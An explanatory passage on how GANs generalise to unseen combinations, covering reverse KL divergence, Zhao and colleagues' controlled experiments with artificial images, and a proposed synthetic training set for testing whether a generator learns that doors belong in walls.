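### Why training treats the two kinds of absence differently

GAN training may tolerate missing people while discouraging doors in the sky. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) discusses several explanations for missing content. One is that training may approximately minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

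$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of photographs of type $i$ and $q_i$ the share of generated pictures of that type. This quantity is large if the generator often makes pictures that are very rare among the photographs. It stays small if the generator leaves out a type that is fairly common.

If 5% of photographs contain people and the generator never draws any, the divergence is $\log(1/0.95)$, or about 0.05. If instead 5% of generated pictures have a door in the sky, while only one photograph in a million does, the divergence is about 0.49, nearly ten times as large.

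The penalty depends on how rare an arrangement is, not on why. If treehouse doors and sky doors each appeared in one photograph in a million, the formula would penalise them equally. Any difference between them would have to come from how the network generalises from its training photographs.

This is only a rough guide to the church generator, because Karras and colleagues mostly used a different loss. But that loss doesn't measure physical possibility either.

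### Controlled tests on new combinations

Experimenters can more easily study how a GAN generalises when they control exactly what the training pictures contain. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained GANs and variational autoencoders on simple artificial images and recorded which new combinations the models produced.

In one experiment, each picture showed a coloured disc with one of 5 sizes, 9 horizontal positions, 9 vertical positions and 5 proportions of red, giving 2,025 possible combinations. Zhao and colleagues used between 10 and 400 of them for training. In another experiment, each picture showed three handwritten digits, and the training set covered between 10 and 160 of the 1,000 possible numbers.

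Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations reproduced those and almost nothing else, while models trained on around 100 also generated a significant number of new ones. Halving or doubling the number of training pictures made no difference, and neither did varying the network's size from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

A third experiment restricted one pair of shapes to about a quarter of the available colour pairs, while the other shape pairs could have any colour pair. With 4 shape pairs and 4 colour pairs, the GAN only occasionally broke the restriction. With 9 of each, it drew the restricted shapes in every colour pair almost equally often, even though the training set contained no exceptions.

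These results are evidence that a GAN can learn a compositional rule, because the models separated shape from colour and recombined them. They also show that a GAN can generate combinations that never appear in its training data. This makes the door result less trivial, because a church generator that recombined objects and backgrounds as freely as these models recombined shapes and colours would draw doors in the sky.

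In the artificial images, though, nothing about a shape made one colour more suitable than another, so there was no general rule to learn. In churches, the missing combinations do follow a pattern, since doors never appear in open sky, whatever its colour or the style of the building below. A network could keep this gap by generalising from the pattern or by reproducing the familiar surroundings of doors.

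Zhao and colleagues' results for single features suggest that a GAN preserves some regularities more easily than others. After training on pictures with exactly six dots, their GAN drew anywhere from four to nine. But when every training picture had its disc in the same location, the generated discs stayed very close to it. If the church generator is similar, it may be good at learning where doors go without learning why they go there. The comparison is limited because the pictures were small and simple, and Zhao and colleagues examined the models' normal output, without forcing any units.

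### A training set for the door question

A version of this experiment for doors would need a training set of artificial scenes that leaves out some sensible arrangements as well as the impossible ones. Computer-rendered scenes would also come with exact object labels, so the test wouldn't depend on a segmenter to label the training data.

Suppose an artificial world has 12 styles of door and 12 kinds of wall, 11 from buildings on the ground and one from a treehouse. Its scenes also contain sky, bare tree trunks and paths paved with the same stones as some of the walls. Doors go only in walls.

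| Background | Possible pairs with a door style | Pairs shown in training |
|---|---|---|
| 11 walls on the ground | 132 | 108 |
| Treehouse wall | 12 | 0 |
| Sky, trunk and stone path | 36 | 0 |

The training set leaves out 36 sensible pairs (24 on the ground and 12 in the treehouse) and all 36 forbidden pairs. Both groups have a training frequency of zero, so frequency alone cannot explain any difference in how the generator treats them. The remaining 108 pairs are about as many as Zhao and colleagues needed before their models produced new combinations.

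The treehouse wall should appear often in the training pictures, with windows but never with a door. If the generator draws the missing door styles only in walls on the ground, it has learned to combine doors with backgrounds that already had some door. If it also draws doors in the treehouse wall but not in the sky, on trunks or on paths, it has extended the pattern to a wall that never had a door in training. Including stone paths tests whether the generator is just responding to the texture of stone.

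The first measurement should use unaltered pictures, to see which pairs absent from training the generator draws by itself. Zhao and colleagues counted a pair as generated if its share of the pictures was at least 10% of the share each training pair would have if all were equally common. With 108 pairs and one door per picture, that is about 9 pictures in 10,000. The second measurement would force the door units on at each background, as in the church experiment. If the generator draws treehouse doors by itself but forcing the units on never adds one, the problem is in the insertion.

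Further training sets could then vary how often treehouse doors appear, such as in 10, 100 or 1,000 of 100,000 pictures, while leaving the rule unchanged. A generator that relies mainly on frequency should add doors to treehouses more readily as the number rises. One that has learned "doors go in walls" should add them even when the training set has none, and improve only a little with more examples.

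A final set of training pictures would reverse the rule, so that doors appear only in the sky. If forcing the door units on then adds doors to the sky but not to walls, the contrast comes from the training pictures. If doors still appear more easily in walls, something in the network's design or in how the units are forced on favours walls regardless of the training pictures.
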